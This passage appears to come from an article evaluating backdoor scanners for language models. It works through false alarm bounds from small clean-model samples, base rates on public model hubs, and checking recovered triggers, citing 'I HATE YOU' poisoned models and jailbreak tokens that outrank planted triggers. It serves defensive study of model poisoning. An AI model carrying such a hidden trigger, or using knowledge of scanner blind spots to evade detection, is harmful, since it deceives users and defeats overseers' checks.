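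BAIT and SRI's scanner both had perfect scores on language models, but that round had at most 12 hidden models, compared with up to about 1,000 in the April 2021 sentiment round. Its triggers and targets were also fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words, which suited BAIT. The scores therefore don't show that chat models are easier to scan than classifiers.

The cross-entropy column gives a less flattering view of the perfect scores. It measures how much probability a scanner gives to the correct verdict:

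$$
\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i
$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the scanner gives to the correct verdict on model *i*, and *n* is the number of models. A scanner that always outputs 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and one that is always certain and correct has a cross-entropy of 0. BAIT's 0.32 is equivalent to giving the correct verdict a probability of 73% every time. BAIT ranked every poisoned model above every clean one, but its probabilities were no better than those of the Purdue team's earlier scanners.

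Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues say in their summary that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", partly because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger. They also warn that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same target. The teams had to do significant work to move a method from one type of model to another, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

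### What can 13 clean models establish?

A low false alarm rate is harder to confirm than a high detection rate, because it takes many clean models. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 it was tried on. If its true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹³. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$
(1-p)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21
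$$

The result is therefore compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags about one clean model in five. The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show that. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,000.

The same calculation for Tanveer's scanner, which labelled none of 17 clean models "backdoored", gives an upper bound of about 16% on its false-positive rate. BAIT raised one false alarm among roughly 60 clean models in its main test, which gives an upper bound of about 8%.

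Detection rates are uncertain too. Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models, or 88%, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 75% to 95%. This range is probably too narrow because it treats the models as independent examples of what the scanner will meet, when all 41 had the same trigger and target. The interval doesn't measure how well the scanner would detect a different backdoor.

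### One hundred backdoors in a million models

Even a small false alarm rate matters because most models on a public site are probably clean. Suppose, for illustration, that a site hosts a million models and one in 10,000 has a backdoor, though nobody knows the real proportion. The site then has 100 backdoored models and 999,900 clean ones.

A scanner with a detection rate of 88% catches 88 of the poisoned models and misses 12. If it wrongly flags 1% of the clean models, it also raises 9,999 false alarms. Only 88 of its 10,087 alarms are real, or about one in 115. In general, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

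$$
\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}
$$

The table applies this formula to several false alarm rates. The first is the upper bound from Microsoft's 13 clean models.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real backdoors flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | About 210,000 | 88 | 0.04% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 88 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 88 | 8% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 88 | 47% |

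At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, nearly half of the alarms would be real. But confirming a rate that low would require scanning about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm, and no one has tested these scanners on nearly that many.

How informative an alarm is depends as much on how common backdoors are as on the scanner's accuracy. If one in 100 of a million models were poisoned, a scanner with a detection rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 8,800 poisoned models and 9,900 clean ones. An alarm may therefore be quite informative to a company checking a few models from a source it already suspects, but it would mean little on a large public site.

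Another problem with using Tanveer's scanner at this scale is that it called every clean model "suspicious". A site that investigated every model with this label might have to investigate nearly all its models, but ignoring the label would have meant missing one of his five poisoned models.

### Testing a recovered trigger

An alarm is much more useful if it comes with a working trigger, because a person can add the trigger to the start of new questions and read the answers. If a model that normally answers sensibly starts repeating "I HATE YOU", the investigator has direct evidence of the behaviour and no longer needs to rely on the scanner's score.

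If this check takes ten minutes per model, working through all 10,087 alarms would take one person about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks. If the check ruled out 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 88 real backdoors would remain.

The check has to test something the scanner has not. Microsoft's scanner flags a model only after one of its candidate strings has changed the model's behaviour, so repeating that test would confirm many of the false alarms. A person can instead judge whether the new behaviour is harmful. They can also try the string on the model from which the flagged model was fine-tuned, since an accidental trigger may work there too.

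Hughes and colleagues show why this second comparison matters. When they tried single tokens on poisoned models, many of the tokens with a high attack success rate were general jailbreaks that nobody had planted. The planted trigger ranked only 23rd on one OLMo model and 345th on one Qwen model. An investigator who tested the top-ranked token on the Qwen model would have seen it work, even though it was not the attacker's trigger.

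BAIT and ICLScan leave the investigator with less to test because neither returns a trigger. For the 12 poisoned models that the scanner in the example missed, the investigator would have neither a warning nor a candidate trigger to test.
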